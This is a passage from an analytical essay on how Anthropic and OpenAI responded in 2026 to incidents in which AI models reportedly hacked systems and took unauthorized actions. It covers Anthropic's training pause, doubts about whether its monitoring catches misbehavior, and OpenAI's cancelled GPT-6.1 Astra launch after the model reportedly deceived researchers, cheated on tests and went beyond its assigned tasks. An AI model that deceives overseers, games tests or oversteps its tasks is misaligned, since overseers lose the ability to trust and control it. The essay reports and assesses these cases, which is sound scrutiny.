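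A company that says its safeguards are good enough needs to be able to measure what they guard against, and Anthropic admitted that it was losing that ability. It was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2's research skills because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. This problem was not new. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that for an earlier model, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

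Mowshowitz disputes another part of the argument, Anthropic's reasoning that its monitoring would notice serious misbehavior by a model. He points out that Anthropic had missed its own models' intrusions until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look back. He also notes that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the report but didn't. He still thinks Anthropic deserves credit for revealing so much that it could have hidden, and that both companies' main release decisions were good given what they knew.

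On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work since April. In Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it had used the training pause to introduce live monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. Most of the work had resumed by then, though some high-risk training was still on hold.

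If the suspension began soon after the incidents came to light in late July, it was probably under way on 14 August, when Anthropic was arguing that it didn't need to pause. A charitable reading is that Anthropic meant a halt to its most capable models, not to particular kinds of training. Even so, readers that month were left thinking that one company had stopped and the other had not, when both had stopped part of their work. Anthropic's public account was very likely incomplete. Calling it dishonest would require the exact dates of the suspension and evidence that whoever approved the August statements knew about it.

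### Whether either choice reveals intention

Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. A planned listing gives a company reasons both to pause training and to express confidence, so it doesn't establish that the pause was staged for investors or that Anthropic's confidence was meant to reassure them. A scandal just before a listing could cost far more than a two-week pause in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes two companies competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a better model.

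Suppose a company that sincerely put safety first would have paused 90% of the time in OpenAI's situation, and a company that cared only about its listing would have paused 60% of the time. The pause is then only 1.5 times as likely from the sincere company, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI was sincere should raise that to 60%. Anthropic's statement is no more revealing, since a sincere company with good safeguards and an insincere one with bad safeguards could both have made it.

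The departures don't settle it either. Axios names four people who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's testing in 2025. Losing so many senior people from one area is a bad sign, but the article doesn't give their reasons. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a safety non-profit, thinks OpenAI was making a genuine effort and that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause served both the company's interests and its principles, and no outsider can tell how much weight each had.

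OpenAI's decision after the pause is somewhat more informative, because the company gave up more. In late September, it called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond the tasks they set. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement at working without human help, so it was holding back something valuable from customers.

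In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, finds it peculiar that anyone debates the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. By that standard, OpenAI met a minimum requirement by cancelling the launch. The cancellation is still evidence that a failed test could stop a launch at OpenAI in 2026, which outsiders could not have known before.

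Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had warned in September that training a model to do better on tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the fault that made it fail. OpenAI could answer him by publishing both models' results on the tests that stopped the earlier model, and results on new tests that were not used to train Astra.
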